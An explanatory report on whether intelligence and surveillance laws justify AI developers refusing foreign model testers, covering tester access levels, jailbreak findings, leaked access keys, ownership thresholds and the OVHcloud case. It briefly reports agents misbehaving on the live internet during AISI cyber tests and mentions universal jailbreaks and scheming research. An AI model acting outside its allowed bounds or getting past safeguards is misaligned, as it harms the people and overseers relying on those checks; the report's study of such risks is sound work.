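# Intelligence and surveillance laws as grounds for refusing foreign testers access to AI models

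## What a foreign tester receives, and how its government could obtain it

Companies that develop advanced AI models often let outside testers examine a new model before releasing it to the public. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or providing knowledge useful for a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from accessing those abilities. If a tester works in a different country from the developer, the tester's government may have the legal power to demand what the tester holds, and the developer can cite that power as a reason to refuse access.

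Four statutes matter most. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States and compel American service providers to help. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody or control" when they receive a valid order, even if the data is stored abroad. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 governs interception, hacking by state agencies and access to communications records, and lets ministers order companies to assist.

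Knowing what these laws let a government take from a tester does not show whether developers refuse testers because of those laws, since a refusal can have another cause. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), for instance, reports that the Trump administration asked American developers to keep unreleased models from Britain's government tester and then dropped the request.

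### Who tests, and with what access

Some testers are government bodies. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department and has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). AISI is foreign to OpenAI, as CAISI would be to a company in Paris or Beijing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries and point out that AISI has no legal power to compel access, so it depends on developers' goodwill. A developer can therefore refuse AISI access without citing a surveillance law or any other legal ground.

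Private evaluators are companies or non-profits. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish unaided. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for models that scheme against their operators. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company also brings in individual specialists, who try their own scenarios on a model and report through surveys, and reviewers, who read the developer's methods and results but run no tests.

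*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access a tester can have to a model. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may let the tester train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access lets the tester see all the model's internal activity and its gradients, the signals that steer training. Outside testers often get only black-box access, and only for days. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

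That scale measures technical depth, and an intelligence service would rank the kinds of access differently. Charnock and colleagues class a test with the safety filters switched off as black-box access. They do the same for a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful, because it lacks the training to refuse. Either is more useful to someone planning an attack than a table of word probabilities.

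Trusted testers do receive these things. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received access to the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought. This access was through an API, which let METR send requests to models that stayed on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk, and its legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared models and information relevant to the AI agents used inside their own companies.

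Government testers have had deeper access to safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received prototypes of protections not yet in use, helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the monitors that watch for such misuse. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts so that AISI could keep attacking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar package: models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, descriptions of the safeguard architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, and direct access to the scores of the classifiers that flag harmful exchanges.

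### What the tester ends up holding

A tester that reaches a model only through an API still accumulates material. In July 2026, AISI ran cyber exercises 122 times across seven models, in its own research environment and with the developers' cyber filters off. Some agents misbehaved on the live internet, and AISI's staff then searched the transcripts of every run, according to its *Incident Report*. A British government body therefore held full records of what these models did in configurations that no customer can buy.

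| What the tester may hold | What a government could do with it | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Reuse any harmful instructions the model gave | Usually until release; far longer for a working attack or weapon method |
| Test results | Learn early what a model can do | Until publication, or until other models catch up |
| Ways past safeguards | Use the public product for barred purposes | Until the developer fixes the flaw |
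| Non-public safeguard details | Look for new ways past, with a map | As long as the design stays in use |
| Keys to versions with reduced safeguards | Use an unguarded model directly | Until the developer revokes the key |
| Business and technical secrets | Help domestic competitors | Weeks for a release date, years for a training method |
| Model weights (rarely) | Run the model without the developer | Until the model is obsolete |

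METR (2026) ranks its data in four levels of sensitivity. The lowest is published material, followed by unpublished results on public models. The third level is outputs from private models and keys to models without production safeguards, and the highest is business secrets (architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents). This order makes sense for protecting a developer's commercial interests, but a government looking for a hacking tool might well rank the third level above the fourth.

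A tester's access keys are easy to overlook. In March 2026 an attacker took a METR key for public models and ran up usage worth about $600,000 over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because it routinely runs very large tests and the developer had granted the credits for free, so no bill arrived. METR guards its keys to unreleased models more closely, but a government that obtained one could use it in the same way, and the tester's own heavy traffic would help hide the misuse.

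Most of what a tester holds loses its value over time, but at very different speeds. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and built an attack on them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, so a government that demanded CAISI's notes a week later would have received a description of flaws that no longer existed. Other findings stay useful longer. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past safeguards across many kinds of request, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguard architecture instead of patching the single exploit. Such a method keeps working until the developer finishes that sort of restructuring.

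Knowledge of a model's abilities also loses value over time. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, perform on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that estimate, a test result from a month before a model's release would give a foreign intelligence service an advantage for perhaps five to eight months, after which the service could run a comparable model on its own computers. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published require confidentiality for longer than that. Testers must keep information confidential for two years after disclosure, and trade secrets for as long as they remain secret.

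The worst case would be a foreign government obtaining a model's weights, but outside testers almost never receive them. Structured access through an API keeps the weights on the developer's servers, though Charnock and colleagues warn that grey-box data can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that white-box data might in extreme cases allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Nobody can recall weights once they leak. AISI notes that recipients of open-weight models can remove the safeguards, pass the model on and run it unmonitored, and the same would be true of anyone with a leaked copy.

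### Four routes to the tester's government

A government that wants something from that table has four ways to get it out of a tester.

If the tester is part of the state, officials elsewhere in the state can simply ask it for what it holds. AISI built its recent cyber test networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), which also helped it tighten security after the July incident (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI and the centre need no warrant to work together, though none of this is evidence that a developer's secrets reached GCHQ. In the United States, PBS News carried an Associated Press report in November 2026 that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White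 House office.

Government testing is meant to share some information with governments. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives one aim as equipping governments with an understanding of AI's risks, and OpenAI lists "sharing the state of frontier technology with the government" among the benefits. A developer that finds this sharing unacceptable should object to government testers as such, since the surveillance statutes have little to do with it.

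In compelled disclosure, the tester means to keep its promise to the developer, but a law or an order makes it hand the material over. OpenAI's contract excerpts let the tester disclose what a law or court order requires, so long as it makes reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure, seeks confidential treatment and allows OpenAI to take part in the proceeding. That clause is sensible for a lawsuit, but it doesn't work when the law forbids the tester to tell anyone about the demand, because the tester cannot invite OpenAI into a proceeding that it must hide. A government can also serve the order on the company that hosts the tester's email or files, and the tester may never find out.

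Covert collection means taking the material by hacking or interception, without the tester's cooperation. Testers are already being targeted. In May 2026, attackers who appeared to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, used AI agents to help probe METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool with a bug that could have given access to some sensitive model data. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR saw no sign that the attackers had found it. An intelligence service from any state could attempt the same thing with more patience and skill. Domestic law may authorise such operations, as the Investigatory Powers Act does in Britain, but refusing a British tester for that reason protects very little, because British agencies could also target a tester in a third country or the developer itself.

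The last route is pressure on staff. Without invoking any law, an official can pressure a researcher who has family in the country or a visa to renew. This risk depends more on the researcher's ties than on where the employer is based, and developers employ foreign nationals too. Testers can reduce the exposure by limiting who knows what, which is part of the reasoning behind the six confidentiality levels that METR (2026) applies to its information. China's law places duties on citizens personally, so pressure on a Chinese citizen can have a legal basis and come close to compulsion.

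A surveillance law is a distinct ground for refusal mainly where it can compel disclosure. One way to check a refusal is to ask whether the objection would still hold if the law were repealed. It would if the tester sits inside a ministry, has poor security or has vulnerable staff, but an objection to an honest, well-defended private evaluator would mostly disappear. In some states where no court restrains the security services, officials may get what they want whatever the statute says. A developer that refuses on that ground needs evidence of how the state behaves, which the text of the statute cannot provide.

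### Five questions to ask of each law

How much a law adds to the risk of compelled disclosure depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Whom does it bind? Some laws reach every organisation and citizen, others only communications providers. A tester outside the class may still keep its files with a cloud company inside it.
2. What can the government demand? A power over stored records reaches transcripts and notes on jailbreaks. A power to require assistance might go further and reach the tester's live access, so that officials could have it put their own questions to an unguarded model.
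3. Who authorises the demand? It may take a judge, a minister or only an officer of the agency that wants the material. The answer determines whether anyone independent weighs a foreign company's interests first.
4. May the tester refuse, or at least tell the developer? A developer that hears of a demand can revoke keys, hurry a fix or go to court. A secrecy duty removes all of that.
5. Does the law cover data held abroad? If it does, storing the transcripts in the developer's country helps only when the tester cannot retrieve them from there.

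## Finding which governments have a hold on a tester

In November 2026 the Canadian government defined what makes a provider of AI computing "sovereign". The provider must incorporate in Canada, have ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority, run its machines in Canada, and process and store data there. Geist (2026) points out in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* that other countries can still claim jurisdiction over such a company's data. The US CLOUD Act, for example, can apply to a Canadian company that has American operations.

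Each link between a tester and a country can give another government the power to demand the tester's files, and adding a link almost never removes that power from a government that already has it. A British tester that moves its transcripts to Frankfurt gives the German authorities a way to demand them and remains subject to British law.

A government has a hold on a tester's material if it can punish someone who could hand the material over. So the developer has to find out which people and companies could retrieve each item, and which governments could fine them, arrest them or seize their property.

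### Tracing the links

The tester should first list the transcripts, notes on jailbreaks, access keys and anything else the test will produce, and name every company and person able to open each item. Those with access will usually include the tester itself, some of its staff, a cloud provider and perhaps an affiliate. The developer can then check for links to governments through incorporation, ownership, offices, staff, servers and hosting.

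The country where a tester is incorporated usually has the strongest hold on it. That country can fine the company, prosecute its directors or dissolve it, even if the files are moved abroad. The hold is weaker if the company registered there only for tax or convenience and has no directors, staff or bank account in the country, because the authorities can then threaten little more than removal from the register. A search of the public register normally shows where a company is incorporated within minutes. Where several companies share one brand, the developer should check the one that will store the material, which may not be the one that signs the contract.

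Ownership takes longer to check. A parent company can usually get its subsidiary's files because it appoints the subsidiary's board, so a government with power over the parent can order it to obtain them. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a commentary by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands for data, describes a Quebec case in which the court found that Toronto-Dominion Bank had enough control over a foreign subsidiary to have to produce the subsidiary's records. A government with power over only the subsidiary has a much weaker hold on the parent, because a subsidiary cannot give its parent orders.

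An investor with a small stake and no board seat may have no right to see anything beyond the annual accounts, so a government gains little by pressuring that investor. But the size of a stake can be a poor guide to control, so the developer should ask who appoints the directors, who can veto decisions, and who could shut the tester down by withdrawing funding. A non-profit such as METR has no shareholders, so the developer only has to trace its board and funders.

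If a tester has an office in a country, that country's government can question the staff and seize property there. It has a firm hold over anything the local staff can open from their desks. It is much less settled whether the government can use the office to reach files that only colleagues abroad can open, which is the central question in the OVHcloud case below.

For a tester's staff, residence generally matters more than nationality. A government can arrest people who live on its territory and search their laptops. It has a weaker hold over citizens living abroad, even where its law binds citizens personally, as China's does.

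American rules differ on how to treat nationality. The Treasury's rule on outbound investment, as republished on CustomsMobile, covers any citizen or permanent resident of a "country of concern" who is not also a US citizen or permanent resident. The Justice Department's rule on sensitive data depends instead on where foreigners mainly live and whom they work for. A Chinese citizen who lives in London and works for a British evaluator would be covered by the Treasury's definition but not automatically by the Justice Department's. The Justice Department's approach is closer to how legal compulsion works, though it will miss a researcher in London whose parents live in Chengdu. Under either approach, the developer needs a list of the people who can open the material, not the nationalities of everyone on the payroll.

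The location of the servers gets more attention than it deserves. A government can seize machines from a data centre on its territory, but the disks are of little use to it if the tester encrypted them and keeps the keys elsewhere. Storing data abroad also gives little protection from a government that has some other link to the tester. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* reports a ruling that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had to give Montreal police a user's subscriber, transmission and location data even though Snap stored the data outside Canada.

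A government can serve its order on the company that hosts a tester's data instead of on the tester, so it matters which governments can give orders to the host, wherever its data centre is. Geist notes that Canada's Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, concedes that foreign courts may still reach data that a Canadian company stores in Canada. According to the Board, departments can be sure of full legal control only if they run the service themselves or use a provider that answers to Canadian law alone. A government's hold through the host is firm if the host can read the files, but weak if the tester encrypts them with keys the host never has.

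An imaginary tester shows how quickly the list grows. Suppose an evaluator incorporated in London has a two-person office in Toronto, keeps its transcripts with an American cloud company in that company's Frankfurt data centre, and employs an engineer who lives in Singapore and can open everything. Five governments have some hold on it:

- Britain can compel the company itself, which is the firmest hold of the five.
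- The United States can order the cloud company to produce the transcripts. How much this yields depends on who has the encryption keys.
- Singapore can compel the engineer, but only for as long as the engineer's login works.
- Canada can question the Toronto staff. If they cannot open the transcripts, it would have to argue that the office gives it power over the London company.
- Germany can seize the machines, and would probably get only encrypted disks.

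The links also differ in how easily the tester can change them. The tester could withdraw the engineer's access the same day and move the transcripts to another host within weeks, but reincorporating in another country would mean setting up a new organisation. Refusing access because of the engineer or the host is therefore premature until the developer has asked the tester to make the change.

### A demand across borders: OVHcloud

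OVHcloud is a French cloud company with a subsidiary in Canada. On 19 April 2024, in a national security investigation, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained a production order from the Ontario Court of Justice. The order required both the French parent and the Canadian subsidiary to hand over subscriber and account data linked to four internet addresses. The servers behind those addresses were in France, Britain and Australia. The police did not ask for the content of any communications.

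The companies replied that the French parent had no physical presence in Canada and that the Canadian subsidiary did not control the records. They also cited a French "blocking" statute, which forbids companies from giving such data to foreign authorities outside official channels. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* lists penalties of up to €90,000 and six months in prison. OVHcloud wanted the police to use the mutual legal assistance treaty between the two countries, under which France would review Canada's request and then issue its own order. France offered to handle the request quickly.

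On 25 September 2025 the judge upheld the order against both companies. According to *What digital sovereignty?*, the judge reasoned as follows:

1. The Canadian subsidiary had "possession or control" of the data. It had helped police with a foreign address before, and it was able to have data preserved.
2. The court had jurisdiction over the French parent because the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada. The group ran data centres there, and its website presented it as one global business.
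3. The French statute applied, but France had seldom enforced it, so the risk of prosecution was small.
4. The police could choose between the treaty and a domestic order.
5. Canada's national security interest outweighed the respect that courts normally show to foreign law.

The commentary disputes nearly every step, and two of its objections seem strong. First, the idea of a virtual presence comes from a 2018 British Columbia case about Craigslist, a classified advertising site that had already said it would hand over the data if it received an order, whereas OVHcloud's parent rejected Canadian jurisdiction outright. Second, treating past help as proof of control punishes subsidiaries for cooperating, even though a subsidiary that once persuaded its parent to share a record had no power to make the parent do so. The commentary suggests that foreign companies' Canadian subsidiaries would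 now be wise to refuse such help altogether.

OVHcloud took the matter to the Ontario Superior Court in October 2025, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. On 31 July 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. Both companies intend to contest the charges. There appears to have been no verdict or other development by early December 2026.

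For a tester with offices in several countries, the ruling means that a small branch can expose the whole organisation to foreign disclosure orders, and that a law at home forbidding disclosure may not stop a foreign judge from ordering it. The ruling is also a reason to keep affiliates separate in practice as well as on paper. If the Toronto office of the imaginary London evaluator has never fetched a file from London for anyone, Canadian police have less evidence that it could.

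The case is weaker evidence that such demands succeed. Twenty-seven months after the order, Canada was prosecuting the companies for not complying, which suggests that the police still lacked at least some of the records. If a tester resisted for that long, its test results could stop being sensitive in the meantime, though a working weapon method or a design secret perhaps would not. But OVHcloud is a large listed company that can pay for years of litigation, and it was free to discuss the order in public. A non-profit with thirty employees might give in after the first letter from a prosecutor, and if the law required secrecy, the developer would never find out.

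### Ownership thresholds

Tracing six links takes time, and each link can be stronger or weaker. Some organisations prefer a rule that names certain countries and excludes any company in which owners from those countries hold more than a set share.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) is the clearest example from an AI developer. In September 2025 the company barred organisations whose ownership puts them under control from places where it does not offer its products, such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. The ban includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Before that, a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary in another country.

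Anthropic argues mainly that companies under the control of authoritarian states "face legal requirements that can compel them to share data" or to cooperate with intelligence services, and that they find such demands hard to resist regardless of where they operate or what their employees want. On this reasoning, a subsidiary's location offers no protection, because the law binds the parent company and the parent directs the subsidiary. The argument holds up well when the parent is a majority owner.

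Anthropic also gives other reasons in the announcement. It worries that these companies could train their own models on Claude's outputs (distillation) and compete with American and allied firms, and it wants AI to serve "US and allied strategic interests". These reasons don't depend on China's intelligence law, so the rule would probably remain if China repealed that law.

Anthropic's announcement sets a rule for customers and does not mention outside testers, so any bearing on them is an inference. A company that refuses to sell its public product to a Chinese-owned firm is unlikely to give that firm an unreleased model with the safeguards off. It might still agree by contract to a narrow, supervised test, even if it would never sell the firm the service. A tester with no owner in an unsupported region is not excluded by the rule, but the rule does not entitle it to access either.

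The US Justice Department draws a similar line in its Data Security Program, which restricts transactions that would give certain governments, or "covered persons" linked to them, access to bulk sensitive personal data about Americans or to government-related data. UW Research's *Covered Persons*, a University of Washington guide that quotes the department's explanation, lists foreign entities that are headquartered in a country of concern, organised under its laws, or at least 50% owned by such a country or by other covered persons. Individuals can also be covered automatically because of where they live or whom they work for. US persons fall outside all these categories, but the department can also designate people and companies by name.

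Joint ventures often divide their shares equally. A company that is exactly half Chinese-owned meets the Justice Department's threshold but not Anthropic's, which requires more than half.

The Justice Department's rule also shows how a government decides which countries to worry about. Under the definition that CustomsMobile reproduces, a country of concern is a foreign government that has engaged in a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to US national security or the safety of Americans, and that poses a significant risk of exploiting the data. The Attorney General decides which countries qualify, with the agreement of the Secretaries of State and Commerce. Because the criterion is the government's behaviour, a country with sweeping surveillance powers but friendly relations with Washington would not qualify. Officials apply the percentage only after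 they have made that political judgement.

The closest parallel to AI testing comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications. Phones, cameras and computers must pass tests in a recognised laboratory before anyone can sell them in the United States, so the laboratories handle products that competitors have not yet seen. In 2025 the FCC stopped recognising laboratories with ties to foreign adversaries, which in practice excluded several dozen that the Chinese government owned or controlled.

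The FCC set its threshold far lower than the other two. Under the definition in CustomsMobile's copy of the rules, one entity counts as "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the direction of" another in any of three situations:

- The other entity has, directly or indirectly, 10% or more of its equity, voting interest or stock.
- The other entity has the power to decide important matters affecting it, whether or not it uses that power.
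- It acts as the other entity's agent or at its request, or the other entity supervises, directs or mostly finances its activities.

The second and third tests cover influence that does not appear in a share register. The funding test is the only part of these three rules that would apply to a non-profit evaluator that depends on a foreign government's grants.

On 29 October 2026 the FCC went further and voted to exclude all Chinese laboratories, even American-owned ones. ChinaTechNews.com's *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) reports that the ban covers laboratories and certification bodies in any country that denies reciprocal treatment to American ones. *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives the starting date as 1 December 2028 and adds that the measure forbids FCC-related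 testing inside those countries.

FCC chair Brendan Carr defended the vote by saying that laboratories see confidential information "often months before the devices enter the market" and could steal intellectual property or let insecure equipment through. An AI developer could make a similar argument about testers. But the ban depends on reciprocity, which is unrelated to what the Chinese government can demand from a laboratory. If Beijing began recognising American laboratories, privately owned Chinese ones could presumably qualify again, even with every Chinese intelligence law still in force. Anyone who cites the FCC's 2026 vote as a precedent for refusing a tester on legal grounds is therefore relying, at least in part, on a trade measure.

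### One ownership chain under three rules

None of these rules applies to AI testers as such, but a developer could copy any of them. Suppose the Chinese state owns all of Company A, headquartered in Shanghai. Company A owns 60% of Company B, a holding company in Singapore, and Company B owns 50% of an evaluator in London. Multiplying the stakes (1.00 × 0.60 × 0.50) gives the Chinese state 30% of the evaluator.

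Anthropic's ownership rule does not exclude the evaluator, because it applies only to shares above 50%. Multiplying the stakes gives Company A an indirect share of 30%, and treating everything Company B owns as Company A's gives exactly 50%. Anthropic could still exclude the evaluator under its broader wording about control, but it would then have to make a judgement that the 50% threshold was meant to avoid.

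Under the Justice Department's rule, the evaluator is a covered person. Company A is covered because its headquarters are in China. Company B is covered because Company A owns at least half of it, and the evaluator is covered because Company B owns at least half of the evaluator. The rule tests each ownership link separately, so it does not matter that Company A's indirect share of the evaluator is only 30%.

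The FCC's 2025 rule would exclude the evaluator too, since 30% is three times the FCC's threshold. Changing the stakes separates the rules further:

| A's share of B | B's share of the evaluator | Chinese state's share, multiplied | Anthropic's 50% line | Justice Department | FCC, 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 36% | Depends on the method | Covered | Excluded |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | Not crossed | Covered | Excluded |
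| 30% | 50% | 15% | Not crossed | Not covered | Excluded |

Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to count indirect ownership, and the result in the first row depends on the method. Multiplying the stakes gives 36%, so the evaluator passes. If each link is checked separately, the evaluator fails, because Company A owns a majority of Company B, which owns a majority of the evaluator. The second method fits Anthropic's reasoning better, because if Beijing gave Company A an order, A could direct B, and B could direct the evaluator.

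Two other changes would reverse some of the results. If private Chinese investors owned Company A, the first two rows would stay the same under the Justice Department's rule, because A would still have its headquarters in China. The FCC's 2025 rule might no longer apply, since it depends on ties to the Chinese state, and the 2026 ban would not cover a laboratory in London. If instead Company A wholly owned an evaluator incorporated in Delaware, Anthropic's rule would exclude the evaluator. The Justice Department would not treat the evaluator as a covered person unless the department designated it by name, because a company organised under American law is a US person.

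### Choosing between a threshold and a trace

The main arguments for a threshold are low cost and predictability. A clerk with access to company registers can apply one, and testers can check whether they meet it before they spend money on a proposal. A developer that applies the same number to everyone is also harder to accuse of favouritism. If the number is published, a tester that fails knows what it has to change, and could for example buy out an investor.

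A rule that counts only owners with more than 50% of the shares misses an owner who has 20% of the equity but most of the votes, and a lender who could bankrupt the company by calling in a loan. An owner could also avoid the rule by selling down from 51% to 50% while keeping the same influence. A 10% threshold catches more of these cases, but also many harmless ones. For example, a state pension fund with 11% of the shares, no board seat and no right to information could not produce any transcripts even if its government ordered it to.

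The thresholds also cover only ownership and, in some of the rules, headquarters or control. An evaluator with only British shareholders passes all three even if its system administrator lives in Shanghai. Ownership thresholds can't be applied to government testers, which have no shareholders. Because the rules apply only to owners from listed countries, they don't address whether Britain or the United States could demand what a tester holds.

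These weaknesses matter less when there are many companies to screen. Anthropic has far too many customers to study each one's board, and the FCC oversees an industry in which, according to Carr, Chinese laboratories tested 82% of devices in 2025. A developer choosing outside testers for a new model may consider only a handful, and what it gives them can be much more dangerous than a subscription. With so few applicants, it can use a threshold as a first filter and then trace the links of everyone who will receive a model with reduced safeguards. A tester that narrowly fails the filter deserves the same examination before being turned away, particularly if its only foreign owner is passive.

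## China: the National Intelligence Law and the laws around it

Anthropic defended its ownership rule by arguing that laws can make Chinese companies share data with the state. People who argue this are usually thinking of Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law.

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) obliges any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep the secrets of that work. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies invoke this duty when they want specific help. China Justice Observer (2020), a legal website, translates the key words of Article 14 as "may require". Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese security policy, translates them as "may demand" in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017).

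Article 5 of the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2020), the Chinese text of the law, gives these powers to the state security organs, police intelligence units and military intelligence. The legislature last amended the law in April 2018, according to *中華人民共和国国家情報法（仮訳）* (2026), a translation that Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, updated in March 2026.

### The text and the five questions

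1. Whom does it bind? It binds every organisation and every citizen, with no exemption for private companies or research bodies. Article 16 goes further and lets officers question any individual, so a foreign researcher working in Beijing would have to expect questions too.
2. What can the government demand? The law doesn't define "support", "assistance" or "cooperation". Under Article 16 officers may read or take files, materials and articles, which would include transcripts and notes on jailbreaks. Article 17 lets them use or requisition communication equipment and premises. An officer at a requisitioned computer that holds a working access key could put questions to an unguarded model directly.
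3. Who authorises the demand? Officers need approval under state regulations, and they must show identification. No article requires a judge's permission.
4. May the tester refuse, or tell the developer? The law contains no right to refuse and no procedure for suspending a demand. Article 27 allows complaints about abuse of power, though Tanner suspects that companies may have to address them to the agencies themselves. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks discipline at work, up to 15 days' detention or a criminal charge. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking state secrets about intelligence work, so a tester that warned the developer could be committing an offence.
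5. Does the law cover data held abroad? No article limits it to data in China, and Article 10 authorises the agencies to work "at home and abroad". In practice they can get anything that someone in China is able to open. Lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches beyond that.

The law does state some limits. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets, and Article 31 provides for punishing those who do. An officer who sold a developer's training method to a Chinese competitor would therefore be breaking the law. But these articles don't stop the agency from reading about the method, and a foreign developer has no independent court where it can enforce them.

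### A duty to help, or a duty not to obstruct

Tanner compares the 2017 law with the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014, which mainly required people to help stop spying against China. He argues that the newer law moves from "defense" to "offense" because it obliges people to help China's own agencies gather information. The law does not define "intelligence", and Article 2 links intelligence work to a concept of national security that includes economic, technological and cultural affairs. Tanner also finds nothing in the text that distinguishes obstruction, which Article 28 punishes, from failing to help.

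Several government publications interpret the law in much the same way. *Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 leaflet from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, states that private organisations and citizens must assist. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes a duty to cooperate, but translates the verb in Article 14 as "request" and finds that much of the law makes explicit what the agencies already did. The FCC adopted the broad reading in a formal decision in June 2020, finding that the law compels Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, "to assist the Chinese government in espionage activities", according to Daily Journal's *FCC Designates Huawei As National Security Threat* (2020).

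A developer that relies on official American documents should check whether they contain the legal analysis it needs. ODNI tells readers not to use its leaflet for legal analysis. In its *Data Security Business Advisory* (2020), the US Department of Homeland Security warns that Chinese law enables data theft but disclaims any legal conclusions about particular businesses. *Huawei and U.S. Law* (Mulligan and Linebaugh, 2021), a long report for Congress, describes years of American action against Huawei without evaluating whether China could require the company to give access to data.

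Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in the Financial Times that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) suggests that Gu's article may be part of an effort by Communist Party legal authorities to defend the law abroad. His argument has some basis in the text. Article 11 directs agencies to collect information about conduct that endangers China's security or interests and involves foreign organisations or individuals. But under Article 2, intelligence work also informs major national decisions and supports economic development, which is hard to reconcile with a purely defensive purpose.

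Even if it is correct, the defensive reading would protect an AI developer less than it might appear to. Chinese officials could plausibly see an American model that can break into well-guarded networks as a threat to China's security, and could then describe a test report on that model as defensive intelligence.

Jeremy Daum, writing for China Law Translate in 2024, argued more carefully that the duty is limited. He doubted that Article 7 was meant to require active participation in gathering or sharing information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the law's penalties apply only to people who obstruct lawful intelligence work. On this reading, a tester that ignored a vague appeal for help would not have broken an enforceable rule. Daum still thought that a company would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services, whatever the statute required.

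The two sides also disagree about a change made during drafting. A May 2017 draft listed enterprises and social organisations among those required to help, while the final text lists only "organisations" and "citizens". Tanner treats this as a concession, though one that may bring foreign businesses little relief. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a report by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, treats "organisations" as a deliberately broad term that covers every kind of company. The firm's reading seems more likely, since a company is an organisation in the ordinary sense of the word.

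### The opinion Huawei commissioned

The most detailed defence of the limited reading is a 37-page opinion that Huawei commissioned from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, and sent to the FCC in May 2018. In the Financial Times article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Yang (2019) put four of the opinion's claims to outside experts.

According to Zhong Lun, no Chinese law allows the authorities to demand that a company build a hidden way into its equipment. The law does not mention such backdoors, but Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoids the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. Another Beijing lawyer, Wang Congwei, said Huawei could not refuse because several laws require companies to assist.

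Zhong Lun also cited the safeguards for companies' legitimate interests and argued that officials may demand help only for clear and specific counter-espionage goals. Yang replied that China routinely asks technology companies for data against the interests of their customers and that it has stretched "national security" to justify investigating charity workers and Chinese employees of foreign media.

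The remaining claim was that the law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, called territory "a red herring" because, he said, anyone who refuses the state will face consequences, "be they legal or more sinister".

Huawei presented the opinion as backed by Clifford Chance, a London law firm. The firm called the analysis sound but added that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* points out that one of the opinion's two authors was a Communist Party member, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the party risk disbarment and prison. This is a reason to give the opinion less weight, but it doesn't refute the argument about backdoors.

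The backdoor argument is mostly irrelevant to an AI tester, which makes no equipment. A tester could instead give an intelligence agency its stored records and its live access to AI models. The lawyers Yang consulted thought Huawei would find it especially difficult to refuse a request for data stored in China.

### If the statute matters less than the state

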